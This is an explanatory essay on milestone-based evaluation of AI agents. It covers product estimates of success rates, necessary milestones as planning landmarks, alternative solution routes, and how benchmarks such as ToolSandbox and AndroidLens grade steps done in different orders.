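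The old numbers are unlikely to apply to newer models. After finding the hidden value in Shao and colleagues' task, Gemini 2.5 Flash finished the task in 205 of 210 runs (97.6%), while Gemini 3.7 Flash finished in 90 of 249 (36.1%). The task and the checkpoint were the same, so an evaluator who reused the older model's success rate after the checkpoint would have overestimated the newer model's rate by a factor of almost three. Off-list shares probably change between models too, since they also depend on how an agent approaches the task.

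*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent comparison. It tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on jobs that require a series of requests to simulated web services. Each job is a chain of up to 20 subtasks, and each subtask is also a separate test that starts with the earlier subtasks already complete. The researchers could therefore multiply the success rates on the separate tests and compare the product with the success rate on the whole chain.

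For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual success rates were both about 84%. For chains of 20, the product predicted 41.4%, but the models succeeded 74.4% of the time.

Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the grader for a chain checks only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depend on, so a run can succeed without completing every subtask. This resembles the difference between ordered and outcome grading. Second, an agent that handles the early subtasks well in a given run tends to handle the later ones well too. Multiplying average success rates misses this because the averages include runs that would have failed earlier in the chain.

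The researchers did not measure how much each reason contributed. But the median successful run on a 20-subtask chain used 14 tool calls, so many successful agents cannot have carried out all 20 subtasks as separate steps. This suggests that the first reason matters.

These figures leave out two of the eleven simulated services with full-length chains. On those two, the grader also checked intermediate steps that the instructions did not mention, and no model passed a 20-subtask chain. Wan and colleagues leave open whether the models could not complete the chains or did not know what the grader required. Including the two services lowers the overall success rate to 60.9%.

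*Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it asked models to reconstruct images from scientific measurements, such as MRI scans. It tested planning, individual pieces of code and the complete job separately. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 17 of the 57 jobs, but on 12 of those 17 it failed the planning test, the code test or both. The result is only loosely comparable to the off-list shares above because the tests were separate runs, and the model may have planned or coded better in the runs that succeeded.

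Passing the planning and code tests did not guarantee success on the whole job, either. Claude passed both tests on seven jobs but failed two of those jobs. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to pieces of code that did not fit together.

A product of step success rates can therefore also be too high. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, gave six models 354 maths problems, each with a list of intermediate steps. On 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model could solve every step separately but never the whole problem, even when the researchers supplied the steps and their answers. The range fell to 24–37% after they removed likely grading errors. They had selected problems on which one model showed this pattern, so the percentages are not typical of maths problems in general.

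On one of those problems, the model Qwen3-8B solved each of the two intermediate steps in all eight attempts but failed all eight attempts at the whole problem. Multiplying its success rates on the steps would give an estimate of 100% for the whole problem. The list left out the last step, combining the results, because its answer was essentially the answer to the problem. A product estimate is too high when the list omits a step and too low when it omits a route.

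### Where the assumption seems to hold

The 2024 researchers did not conclude that evaluators should never multiply milestones. In an earlier account of the experiment, they name one of the DeepMind team's own tasks, creating a Bitcoin wallet, as a good fit. Its milestones are:

1. Download the software.
2. Create a wallet.
3. Generate an address.

They found it hard to imagine another way to do the task or another order for the steps. They expected the product to be more precise than an estimate from whole trials for a task like this. They also expected such tasks to become rarer as evaluations became more complex.

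This was a judgement rather than a result, because the wallet was not among the ten tasks they tested. It may also depend on the agent. A Bitcoin address is calculated from a random number by a published method, so an agent that programs well could write a short script to produce one without downloading wallet software. A grader that checked for the download would mark the first milestone as failed.

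Overlooking such a route matters more as the number of attempts grows. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed the "Implement paper" result, in which every trial failed. If the milestones are the only route, and success rates from the prepared states are no lower than in real use, the result supports a claim that even 166 complete trials have less than a 1% chance of producing a success. An unlisted route that worked once in 1,000 trials would raise that chance to at least 15%.

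## Alternative solution paths

A milestone is *necessary* if every valid solution passes it. If a list contains only necessary milestones, every trial that ends correctly will have passed them all. Some correct solutions skip an unnecessary milestone, so a grader that checks for it will mark them as incomplete, and a product estimate will leave them out.

### Landmarks in automated planning

Researchers in automated planning have an exact version of this idea. A planner is a program that receives a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions (a plan) that reaches the goal. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, define a *landmark* as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that works. If sᵢ is the state after i actions, then a fact L is a landmark when

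$$\text{for every plan } a_1,\dots,a_n \text{ that reaches the goal:}\quad L \in s_i \ \text{ for some } 0 \le i \le n$$

Their example is a toy-block puzzle in which a robot arm can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Block D sits on block C, and the goal is to have C on A and B on D. Every plan has to move C, and so has to take D off it first. "Nothing is on C" is therefore a landmark, although the goal does not mention it.

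Facts in the goal are always landmarks, because every successful plan ends with them true. Facts that hold at the start are also landmarks, because the definition counts the state before the first action. But these starting facts would be useless as milestones, since every agent would pass them without doing anything.

*Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) also defines a "natural ordering" of one fact before another, which holds if, in every plan, the first is true at some time before the second is true. In these terms, the ordered-milestone assumption is roughly that each milestone is a landmark and has a natural ordering before the next one.

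Proving that something is a landmark is hard. To find out whether opening the fridge is necessary, a planner can rule out every state in which the fridge is open and search for a plan that still works. If no such plan exists, opening the fridge is a landmark. Each such check is itself a planning problem, and Hoffmann and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Deciding whether a task has any solution is exactly as hard, according to *The More the Merrier?!* (2020), so most programs for finding landmarks look for only some of them.

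An incomplete set of landmarks is good enough for grading. If an evaluator overlooks a necessary milestone, the progress score becomes coarser, but no valid solution loses credit. Including an unnecessary milestone is more harmful, because a valid solution that skips it loses credit.

Evaluators of AI agents usually can't run the planner's test because they have no complete list of actions. An agent with a command line, for example, can write a new tool in the middle of a task. Evaluators can instead check whether successful trials pass the milestone. If 50 successes all pass it, the share of successes that bypass it is probably below about 6%. This share is arguably more relevant to a product estimate, since a route that the agent almost never takes has almost no effect on its success rate. However, the DeepMind team designed its method for tasks with no successful whole trials, so evaluators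 would have no successes to check.

### Which of the egg milestones are necessary

Ma and colleagues describe the four subgoals of the egg task as necessary. Whether they are depends on the kitchen:

| Milestone | All eggs in the closed fridge | Another egg on the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | necessary | not necessary |
| Take an egg from the fridge | necessary | not necessary |
| Clean the egg in the sink | necessary if nothing else can clean it | necessary if nothing else can clean it |
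| Put the egg in the microwave | necessary (part of the goal) | necessary (part of the goal) |

The goal is worded the same way in both kitchens, so nobody could tell from the instruction alone whether the list of milestones is right. A person who solves the task once, finds the egg in the fridge and writes down what happened will produce the same four milestones in either kitchen. The list may well be correct for the room that Ma and colleagues labelled, but it is incorrect when reused in a room with a second egg.

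The planning paper *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) defines a *disjunctive landmark* as a set of facts of which at least one must be true at some point in every valid plan. Suppose an agent needs an egg and can take one from either the fridge or the counter. Neither "took an egg from the fridge" nor "took an egg from the counter" is a landmark on its own, but together they form a disjunctive landmark because at least one of them must be true. A grader that accepted either would give credit for both routes.

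The same work distinguishes facts that must become true from actions that an agent must carry out. If the goal asks for a clean egg, the fact "the egg is clean" is necessary, but the action "clean the egg in the sink" is necessary only if nothing else can clean it. Actions are riskier milestones because they stop being necessary when someone adds another way to get the same result.

### Rewriting the task until one route is left

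Ma and colleagues removed alternative solutions from some of AgentBoard's tasks by editing them so that each goal had a single set of subgoals. Many of these tasks come from ScienceWorld, a text-only simulation in which agents carry out school science experiments. One original task was to vaporize a liquid, which an agent could do with either a stove or a blast furnace. The edited version requires the stove.

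Ma and colleagues give a good reason for restricting the rooms and tools. Their progress score is the highest share of milestones that any state so far has matched, and that share has no single value if there are several lists of milestones. Suppose two rooms each contain a thermometer, and the agent has picked one up in the workshop. It may be halfway to the goal on a route through the workshop but have hardly started on a route through the kitchen.

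AgentBoard's developers edited 36 ScienceWorld tasks and four tasks in BabyAI, a simulation in which agents find objects on a grid. They correctly report that this is less than 5% of all problems, but the 36 tasks make up 40% of AgentBoard's ScienceWorld tasks. More than half of the roughly 1,000 tasks in AgentBoard have no list of milestones, because a program compares the current state directly with the goal. Of the tasks that do have a list, about 9% needed an edit.

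The edits can be extensive. In one original task, the agent has to freeze orange juice, and the instructions tell it only to focus on the substance and then do something that changes its state. The edited version names the room (the kitchen) and the permitted objects (a metal pot, a freezer, a thermometer and a fridge), and it tells the agent to monitor the temperature. The new milestones are:

1. Move to the kitchen.
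2. Open the freezer.
3. Open the fridge.
4. Get a temperature reading from the thermometer.
5. Have solid orange juice.

Juice can freeze without anyone measuring its temperature. The thermometer reading is a necessary milestone only because the edited instructions added it as a requirement.

Other parts of AgentBoard achieve the same thing through tool design. For tasks in which agents look up weather, films or research papers, Ma and colleagues made sure that no tool's function could be reproduced with other tools, so every goal has one fixed set of required actions. This is tidier than rewriting the instructions, but it only works when evaluators control all of the tools.

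Ma and colleagues defend the restriction by pointing out that one set of subgoals still allows many trajectories. In a BabyAI task, the agent has to go to a red ball behind it. It can turn around and walk to the ball, or wander over to a grey box first. Both trajectories pass the two milestones, "find a red ball" and "go to the red ball". So the score does not require one exact sequence of commands. But a detour between the same milestones is not a different method, and the edits were only necessary because some tasks had more than one method.

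They also write that the edits do not change the tasks' difficulty. That seems doubtful for the orange juice task. In the original, the agent has to work out that a freezer would help and then find one. The edited instructions give it both the method and the room, so the score no longer reflects whether the agent can choose a method.

Dictating the method also stops the score from measuring whether an agent can recover when one method fails. Suppose an agent vaporizes the liquid with the stove half of the time and, when that fails, succeeds with the furnace half of the time. Its success rate is 75% on the original task but 50% on the edited one, which requires the stove. Another agent might never think of the stove but be able to use it when told to, so its success rate would go up. Dictating the method can therefore raise or lower the success rate, and the only way to find out which is to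 run the same agents on both versions.

Missing some valid solutions may be acceptable when comparing models on a benchmark. It is harder to accept in a test for dangerous capabilities, which is meant to show whether a model can achieve a result by any method. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would not restrict it to the evaluator's preferred method.

### Listing the accepted routes

Evaluators can also keep the task unchanged and specify several valid paths. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) represents each task as a deterministic finite automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows, where each arrow stands for a tool call. The grader starts at the first state and follows the arrow for each call the agent makes. If the calls lead to an accepting state, the agent has taken a valid path.

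The diagram for the kitchen with two eggs would split at the start. One branch would go through "open the fridge" and "take an egg from the fridge", and the other through "take the egg from the counter". The branches would then join, so the steps for cleaning and the microwave would appear only once. Because branches can share steps, a small diagram can describe many paths. Five stages with three ways to complete each give 243 paths, but the diagram needs only six states and 15 arrows.

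Knowing which arrows to draw is difficult. *Beyond the Final Answer*, which proposes a way to assess trajectories without any reference, calls annotating all valid trajectories "prohibitively expensive". Small omissions also compound. If each of the five stages has four valid methods and the evaluator thinks of three, the diagram accepts 243 of 1,024 valid paths, or 24%. It could accept a much higher share of valid *trials* if the agent favours the obvious methods.

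Michelakis and colleagues compute five metrics from the automaton, which cover correctness, order, harmful calls and efficiency, among other things. *DetourBench* (2026), another benchmark that examines whole trajectories, objects to the measure of efficiency. As *DetourBench* describes it, *CORE* takes the longest accepted path that is no longer than the agent's own trajectory, and divides its length by the length of that trajectory. Suppose a task has two accepted paths, with four and six calls:

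| Calls the agent made | Longest accepted path within that length | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | none | undefined |

An agent that needs only three calls gets no efficiency score, because no accepted path is that short. The measure therefore fails when an agent finds a valid solution better than any on the list. A smaller problem in the table is that an agent that makes five calls scores lower than one that makes six, because the length of an agent's trajectory determines which path the measure compares it with.

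*DetourBench* avoids the problem by computing the shortest solution instead of asking a person to write one. In its tasks, agents look up records and documents, such as software advisories and customs rulings, and then commit to a decision. Each task is a finite map of what the agent can open and what each item reveals. A program searches the entire map for the smallest number of lookups that leads to success. No agent can succeed with fewer lookups, so the minimum divided by the agent's count is always between 0 and 1 for a successful trial. On one task with a minimum of 15, all five models succeeded every time, and their averages ranged from 17.0 to 21.7 lookups.

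With a complete map, the researchers could also test necessity directly by deleting each item on the shortest route in turn and repeating the search, which is the planner's test for a landmark. Of 314 items across 25 tasks, 309 were necessary, because deleting any one of them made the goal unreachable. The other five had substitutes. In one task, deleting one of three records would only have made the solution somewhat longer, though a person might have felt quite sure that the record was necessary.

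The 98% necessity rate is largely a product of the design. The environment prevents an agent from reaching the goal until it has opened certain records, even if it could have worked out the right decision without them. *DetourBench* notes that the deletion test does not show that a record's content matters. For four tasks, the researchers therefore changed individual facts and checked whether the correct decision changed. In the customs task, moving an import date from April to June 1993 raised the correct duty from 5.3% to 20%, while replacing twelve irrelevant records had no effect. The evidence in these four tasks is necessary in a stronger sense, since anyone who ignored it could get the decision wrong.

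Most agent tasks are too open-ended for this method. The largest part of the work is building an environment small enough to search, and nobody could map a real computer network or a programming project in this way.

### Accepting any tool with the same effect

A milestone can also specify an effect and let the agent choose how to produce it. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) applies this to agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An agent first pursues a goal on live services. If it succeeds, a language model turns the record into a set of checkpoints. Some checkpoints require a certain value to appear. Others require an effect and list the tools that would produce it, called an *equivalence set*. Calling any tool in the set with suitable inputs passes the checkpoint. The order of checkpoints matters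 only where one effect depends on another.

In the paper's worked example, a user wants to compare Apple, Microsoft and Google. The reference run fetched general information on the three shares, quarterly earnings, a year of prices, balance sheets and income statements. For the year of prices, the checkpoint accepts either of two tools, `download` or `get_price_history`. In planning terms, this is an attempt to write a disjunctive landmark.

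The other four effects in the example each have only one accepted tool, which is typical. Of the benchmark's 4,651 checkpoints of this kind, only 721 (15.5%) accept more than one tool, although one accepts twelve. The other 84.5% are called effects, but the grader checks each one by looking for a call to one particular tool.

This might mean that most tools have no substitute. The researchers audited 100 tasks by hand and found that all 67 listed alternatives were equivalent. An agent that uses an unlisted equivalent fails the checkpoint, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how many equivalent tools the lists leave out.

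In the same audit, 261 of 264 checkpoints corresponded to a successful call in the reference run, and the researchers judged all 261 to be necessary. But they compared each checkpoint with the run it came from. One solution may require a call that another doesn't use, as with opening the fridge, so the audit mainly shows that the language model didn't add pointless steps. It provides much less evidence about routes outside the reference run.

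Kamiński and colleagues ran the grader on the reference runs and found that, for 104 of the 750 tasks in their main test, the reference run missed at least one of its own milestones. If the grader judged the run correctly, a milestone that a known solution misses cannot be necessary. Agents passed 12% of attempts on these tasks, compared with 55% on the others. Excluding these tasks raised every model's score by about six percentage points and did not change the ranking. Any evaluator with a reference solution can run this check in minutes.

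#### Replaying recorded results

The benchmark's main test uses recorded tool results instead of live services, which restricts routes more than the equivalence sets do. When an agent calls a tool, the software looks for a similar call in the recording and returns the stored result. If there is none, the agent gets an error. Kamiński and colleagues state that a completely new route therefore fails.

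They chose replay because live data changes. When they repeated 246 of the reference runs on the live services, only 33% of the completed calls returned the same result as before. Two models tested live a week apart would have faced different tasks. Replay makes the comparison between models fair, but it puts agents that do something original at a disadvantage.

Replay may undo some of the flexibility that the equivalence sets provide. Kamiński and colleagues write that replay accepts any tool in the set as long as the reference run used that tool. In the share-price example, the reference run used `download`. The checkpoint lists `get_price_history` as equally good, but an agent that called it would presumably get an error because the recording has no result to return.

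#### What human reviewers found

To check the grader, annotators reviewed all 750 results of one model, the strongest of those that the researchers ran on their own hardware. They made 975 judgements in total, because more than one person reviewed some of the results:

| | Annotator: pass | Annotator: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: pass** | 488 | 26 |
| **Grader: fail** | 230 | 231 |

The annotator agreed with 94.9% of the grader's passes but only 73.7% of its verdicts overall. In 230 of the 256 disagreements, the grader failed a run that the annotator would have passed. Kamiński and colleagues describe the grader as deliberately conservative and treat its scores as lower bounds.

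The size of the gap deserves more attention than they give it. Annotators passed 73.6% of the runs and the grader passed 52.7%, a difference of 21 percentage points. The grader failed 32% of the runs that annotators considered valid. These made up half of all the runs it failed, so a reported failure was an unreliable sign that a run was invalid.

Alternative routes probably explain only part of this. The grader also fails a run if an expected value does not appear, and some of the faulty tasks described above are among the 750. The researchers do not divide the 230 cases by cause. They asked four language models to review 4,500 failed tool checkpoints from across the benchmark, and the models overturned only about 5%, which seems to suggest that unlisted equivalent tools are rare. However, the models could credit only successful calls, and under replay a call that the reference run never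 made returns an error, so the review would have missed cases where agents tried other tools and received errors.

The annotators also covered only one model. A grader that fails unusual solutions will presumably lower the scores of models that find more of them by a larger amount, so the 21-point gap may differ for other models.

### Stating the result and not the means

These designs handle alternatives differently, but they all suggest that a milestone should state what has to be true and leave open how the agent makes it true. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turns this advice into a set of rules for web tasks in which the user changes their mind partway through. For example, a user might ask for a flight from New York to Los Angeles, and ask for nonstop flights only after the agent has found some results.

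The software needs a rule for when to deliver the new request. If it did so after a fixed share of the agent's steps, different agents would receive the request at different stages of the task. In a subset of the tasks, the right moment came on average 57% of the way through the work on the first request, but for the typical task it varied by 36 percentage points between agents. Zhang and colleagues therefore tie each new request to a milestone, which they define as an "inevitable semantic stage". Any successful attempt at the current goal should reach it, whatever the agent clicks on. This is very close to an everyday-language version of the definition of a landmark.

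A language model reviews each proposed milestone against five criteria:

- Everything in the milestone follows from what the user has asked for so far. If the user asked for a hotel, the milestone cannot require a five-star hotel.
- Every successful attempt has to reach it. If the agent can finish from the page of search results, the milestone cannot require it to open one of them.
- It does not depend on a particular click, page or sequence of operations.
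- The current web page is enough to tell whether the agent has reached it.
- If the next request is conditional, the milestone does not assume how the condition will turn out.

They also avoid milestones that require a particular outcome. The milestone "The search is complete" is met even if the search finds nothing, because an agent can search correctly and get no matches.

The review relies on a language model's judgement, so it cannot establish that a milestone is necessary in the planner's sense. Zhang and colleagues add a safeguard that most milestone scores lack. If an agent says it has finished while requests are still waiting, the software delivers the next one, provided the agent has steps left. A badly chosen milestone then delays a request but doesn't cause the run to fail.

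Under the instructions for writing milestones, necessity is "a baseline, not a goal". The completed task is a necessary milestone, and so is any fact that holds from the start, but neither shows how far an agent has progressed between the two. According to the instructions, a milestone should mark an early stage that agents will reliably reach even if they take different routes.

The egg list shows what this advice costs. Stated as results, the milestones would be:

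1. The agent is holding an egg.
2. The egg is clean.
3. The clean egg is in the microwave.

Both eggs now count, and so does the bowl of water, if the grader can tell a clean egg from a dirty one. But this change removes one milestone, so an agent that opens the fridge and gets no further now scores zero instead of 0.25. The change affects a product estimate less. If all the eggs are in the fridge, the first two success rates from the earlier example, 0.9 and 0.8, merge into one rate of 0.72, and the estimate for the whole task is still 18%.

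Evaluators who restart agents at such a milestone have another reason to sample the starting states from the agent's own successes. Two runs can reach the same milestone with different numbers of turns left. An agent that picked up the egg from the counter has more turns left than one that searched the whole kitchen.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful stages may be harder to identify when successful trajectories differ widely. The Bitcoin wallet task may have become an example. An agent that can generate an address with its own script still needs to reach only the last of the three milestones, so grading it on the necessary milestones is the same as grading the outcome.

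## Steps that can be done in any order

Even if every milestone on a list is necessary, the task may not require completing them in the listed order. An evaluator who enforces that order will fail agents that completed every milestone in a different order.

### Where an order comes from

Sometimes one step can't be done until another is finished. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) tested agents with simulated versions of the tools on a phone. An agent can't send a text message until cellular service is on, and it can't turn on cellular service while the phone is in low battery mode. No other order can work, so an evaluation that requires this one excludes no valid solution.

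In other tasks, a rule sets the order. One robot task in *HeLM* (2026) is to press the red, green and blue buttons in that order, so a robot that presses them in any other order fails.

Many required orders have neither basis. Someone had to write the steps down one after another, and the sequence became part of the test. In the DeepMind team's "Build product" task, the second milestone is signing up for Spoonacular, an online service that supplies recipe data, and the third is installing Flask, a package for building websites. An agent can install Flask before it has an account. Other examples, from Højmark and colleagues, are crosswords and debugging a large codebase, where several bugs may be equally good places to start. Requiring an order in tasks like these is a mistake because it fails agents that did nothing wrong.

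The wording of a task doesn't always show whether its steps must be done in order. *AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents that operate phones, includes a task to "first" look at the page for buying a bike card in a payment app, "then" view the user's insurance policies and "finally" look at the membership privileges. The user presumably doesn't care which page comes first, but an annotator could take the wording literally and require that order. Cao and colleagues classify 65 of their 571 tasks as having unrelated subtasks, so this decision comes up fairly often.

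### Total orders, partial orders and no order

A *total order* specifies which step comes first in every pair of steps. Any numbered list is a total order. A list of four steps fixes the order of six pairs, including some its author may never have thought about, such as steps 1 and 4.

If n steps can be done in any order, every sequence of them is valid. There are n! (n factorial) such sequences, which is n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

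A *partial order* sets which step comes first for some pairs of steps and leaves the other pairs free. The rules can't form a loop, and if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C. The checkpoints of DynamicMCPBench, from the previous section, form a partial order. People often draw a partial order as a graph with an arrow from each step to the steps that must follow it. A sequence of all the steps in which every arrow points forward is called a *topological sort*.

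For four steps, the number of valid sequences depends heavily on the rules:

| Rules for steps A, B, C and D | Valid sequences | Share that a single list keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C, then D | 1 | 100% |
| A first, D last, B and C free | 2 | 50% |
| A first, the others free | 6 | 17% |
| None | 24 | 4% |

The list A, B, C, D in the second row correctly accepts that sequence but wrongly rejects A, C, B, D, which is just as good.

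### What a false order costs

Suppose a program has three independent bugs. An agent fixes all three in 60% of its trials and takes them in random order. There are six equally likely orders, and only one matches the evaluator's list, so ordered grading gives a success rate of 10%. A product estimate approximates the ordered rate, so it would also be about 10%. With four bugs and the same true success rate, the ordered rate would be 2.5%, and with five it would be 0.5%.

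Real agents tend to work in a habitual order, which can make the loss much smaller if the list uses a similar order. The ordered rate is the true success rate multiplied by the share of successes that follow the listed order. If the list goes through the file from top to bottom and 80% of the agent's successes do too, the 60% success rate becomes 48%. But the loss then varies between models, so a new model that starts with whichever bug breaks the most tests could score below its predecessor while fixing just as many bugs.

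Progress scores can suffer as well. Imagine a grader that looks for the fix to bug 1, then for a fix to bug 2 that came later, and so on down the list. If the agent fixes all n bugs in random order, it gets credit for at least k of them only when the first k happened in the listed order, which has a probability of 1/k!. The average number of credited fixes is therefore

$$1 + \frac{1}{2!} + \frac{1}{3!} + \dots + \frac{1}{n!} \;<\; e - 1 \approx 1.72$$

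With three bugs, the average progress score is 56%. With ten it is 17%, for an agent that fixed everything.

Evaluators can still make a product estimate for a task like this if they define the milestones by how many bugs are fixed, not which ones. The milestones are then "at least one bug fixed", "at least two" and "all three". No agent can fix three bugs without having fixed two, so the ordered-milestone assumption is true by definition, as it was for the thresholds in the earthquake simulation. If 90% of trials fix at least one bug, 80% of those fix a second and five in six of those fix the third, the product is the correct 60%. The starting states should come from the agent's own runs, because a single reference solution would always leave the same bugs unfixed, and those might be the hard ones.

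### Two ways to give credit

A progress score needs a rule for steps completed out of order. A *predecessor rule* counts a step only if all the steps that should come before it are complete, while a *whenever rule* counts it no matter when it happens. Suppose an agent completes steps 1, 3 and 4 of a five-step list. It scores 1/5 under the predecessor rule, because steps 3 and 4 don't count without step 2, and 3/5 under the whenever rule.

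The predecessor rule gives such a low score only because the list is a total order. If step 3 depends only on step 1, and step 4 only on step 3, the rule also gives 3/5 when applied to the correct partial order.

When the steps can physically be done in only one order, the two rules should give the same score, since no agent can reach a later step without completing the earlier ones. The scores differ when the grader makes mistakes. If it misses one completed step in ten, an agent that completes all five steps scores 90% on average under the whenever rule but only 74% under the predecessor rule, because each missed step also removes credit for the steps after it.

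The predecessor rule is sometimes justified, because a step can be worthless without the ones before it. In the egg task, an agent might wash an egg that was on the counter and then open the fridge. The whenever rule gives credit for opening the fridge, although this did nothing for the goal. If a rule requires a certain order, taking a step too early violates it. *SIGIL* (2026) therefore marks every requirement attached to a broken ordering rule as failed, which can include both of the steps that the agent swapped.

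*SiMDex* (2026), a study of robot hands, scores different tasks by different rules. Assembling and using a drill is a chain of stages, so a robot that fails at one gets zero for the later ones. The pick-and-place task also has a fixed order, but a robot that fails with one of the four objects can still try the next, and the study scores each object independently.

Benchmarks for computer use differ in a similar way. *OSWorld 2.0* compares all the checkpoints with the final state of the computer and ignores their order, to allow for different solutions. Steps can therefore earn credit whenever they are done, but only if their results are still there at the end. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead removed tasks whose subgoals don't depend on one another in sequence, to avoid overly simple tasks such as opening a video and then an unrelated document. The remaining 305 tasks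 have an average of 9.2 subgoals, and the listed order should reflect real dependencies. But independent steps can be hard too, and this filter would presumably have removed a task to fix ten unrelated bugs.

Some software now lets the evaluator choose whether steps must happen in a set order. Apple's *ToolCallEvaluator* (2026), for example, supports both ordered sequences and unordered expectations, and it reports a strict and a partial result.

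### ToolSandbox: matching a trial to a graph

Lu and colleagues built their grader around partial orders. In their main example, a user asks the agent to send a text message while cellular service is off. The milestones are:

1. Cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right details, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the message-sending tool with the right details, after milestones 1 and 2.
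4. The message is in the phone's database, after milestone 3.

The only freedom is between the first two, so there are two valid sequences. The grading works as follows:

1. The software saves a snapshot of the conversation and the phone's data at every turn.
2. It compares every milestone with every snapshot and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. A setting has to match exactly, while the text of a message can match loosely.
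3. It considers the possible ways of assigning the milestones to turns, allowing only those that obey the arrows of the graph.
4. It keeps the assignment with the highest average similarity.

With m milestones v₁ to vₘ, and f(vᵢ) for the turn assigned to milestone vᵢ, the score is

$$\text{score} = \max_{f}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{sim}\big(v_i, f(v_i)\big)$$

The following table applies this to a trial like the one Lu and colleagues describe. The similarities are invented. The agent tries to send the message before turning on cellular service, gets an error, turns the service on and tries again.

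| Turn | What happens | 1: service on | 2: contacts searched | 3: sending tool called | 4: message in database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User makes the request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Agent searches the contacts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Agent tries to send, gets an error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Agent turns on cellular service | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Agent sends the message | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
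| 6 | Agent tells the user it is done | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best assignment matches milestone 2 to turn 2, milestone 1 to turn 4, milestone 3 to turn 5 and milestone 4 to turn 6. All four similarities are 1, so the score is also 1. The failed attempt on turn 3 does not lower the score, because the grader can use the later call. Lu and colleagues measure efficiency separately, by counting turns.

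If someone had written the milestones as a strict list, with cellular service before the contact search, no assignment could match both, because the agent searched the contacts first. The best possible score would be 0.75, for example with milestone 1 placed on turn 1, where its similarity is zero, and the other three milestones given full credit. Since the grader uses the best fit over the whole trial, a step out of order loses its own share of the score but doesn't cancel the credit for later steps.

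The graph still enforces the real dependencies. Some models issue several tool calls at once to save time, which fails if one call needs the result of another. On scenarios with dependencies like the cellular one, GPT-4 scored 69.2 out of 100 and Claude 3 Opus scored 74.5, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 82.6 and 84.5. Lu and colleagues attribute the larger models' lower scores to their tendency to issue dependent calls at the same time. These models are long obsolete, but the result shows that a grader can accept the contact search in any order and still penalize real ordering mistakes.

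The main drawback is the labour. Two experts created the 1,032 scenarios, and Lu and colleagues write that defining milestones takes many iterations and a deep knowledge of the tools. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) uses a language model for a later step, after someone has worked out the correct graph of milestones. The model turns the graph into written grading notes, with words such as "before" and "after" only where one milestone depends on another.

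Researchers still use ToolSandbox, sometimes with a cutoff that turns its score into a pass or a fail. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts a scenario as a success if its score is above 0.55. An agent that perfectly matches three of four milestones therefore passes, even if the one it misses is the last.

### AndroidLens: searching for one milestone at a time

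AndroidLens tasks take a person about 26 steps on average. Cao and colleagues ran agents on real phones for 110 of the tasks and used GPT-4o to judge the screenshots. Some milestones are ordered, such as checking a schedule and then notifying someone about it. Others form unordered groups, such as filtering products by price and by brand. The grader works through the list like this:

1. It shows GPT-4o the first segment of the trial, by default about ten steps, and asks whether the first milestone is complete.
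2. If so, GPT-4o gives the number of the step that completed it. The search for the next milestone starts at the following step.
3. If not, the grader moves on to the next segment and keeps looking for the same milestone.
4. For an unordered group, it asks about all the milestones in the group at once. The search then continues after the latest completion that GPT-4o found.

The conference version, *AndroidLens* (2026), describes the same procedure. It includes no way to skip an unmet ordered milestone and try the next one.

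Suppose the milestones, in order, are A, B and C, and the agent completes B at step 4, A at step 12 and C at step 20. The grader finds A at step 12, then looks for B from step 13 until the trial ends, so it never checks for C. The agent has completed all three milestones but scores 1/3. It would also score 1/3 if it skipped B or if GPT-4o overlooked B. One early or missed milestone therefore blocks credit for all the later ones, and an agent that completes milestones 1, 3 and 4 of five scores 1/5. Blocking also lowers the success rate, because a task counts as successful only if the grader finds every milestone.

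However, an early step can still count if its result stays visible, because GPT-4o judges what is on the screen. If B was setting a brand filter and the filter is still visible at step 13, the grader can credit B then and move on to C. A message sent at step 4 would probably not appear again unless the agent reopened the conversation.

Unordered groups keep their own members from blocking one another, but they can't express every partial order. For example, when the phone is in low battery mode, the agent has to turn that mode off (A) before it turns on cellular service (B), but it can search the contacts (C) at any time. The valid sequences are ABC, ACB and CAB. If an annotator puts A first and groups B with C, the grader fails CAB. If the annotator instead groups A with C and puts B last, the grader fails ABC. ToolSandbox's graph accepts all three valid sequences and no others.

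If all three steps were in one group, the grader would also accept sequences with B before A. That is harmless here because the phone prevents them. This suggests that annotators can let the environment enforce physical orders and write an order into the grader only if a rule requires it.

Cao and colleagues justify their design by arguing that unordered milestones are usually a small part of a task and that the process as a whole still moves forward in time. They also found GPT-4o more reliable on short segments than on a whole trajectory, because it made more errors when following long sequences.

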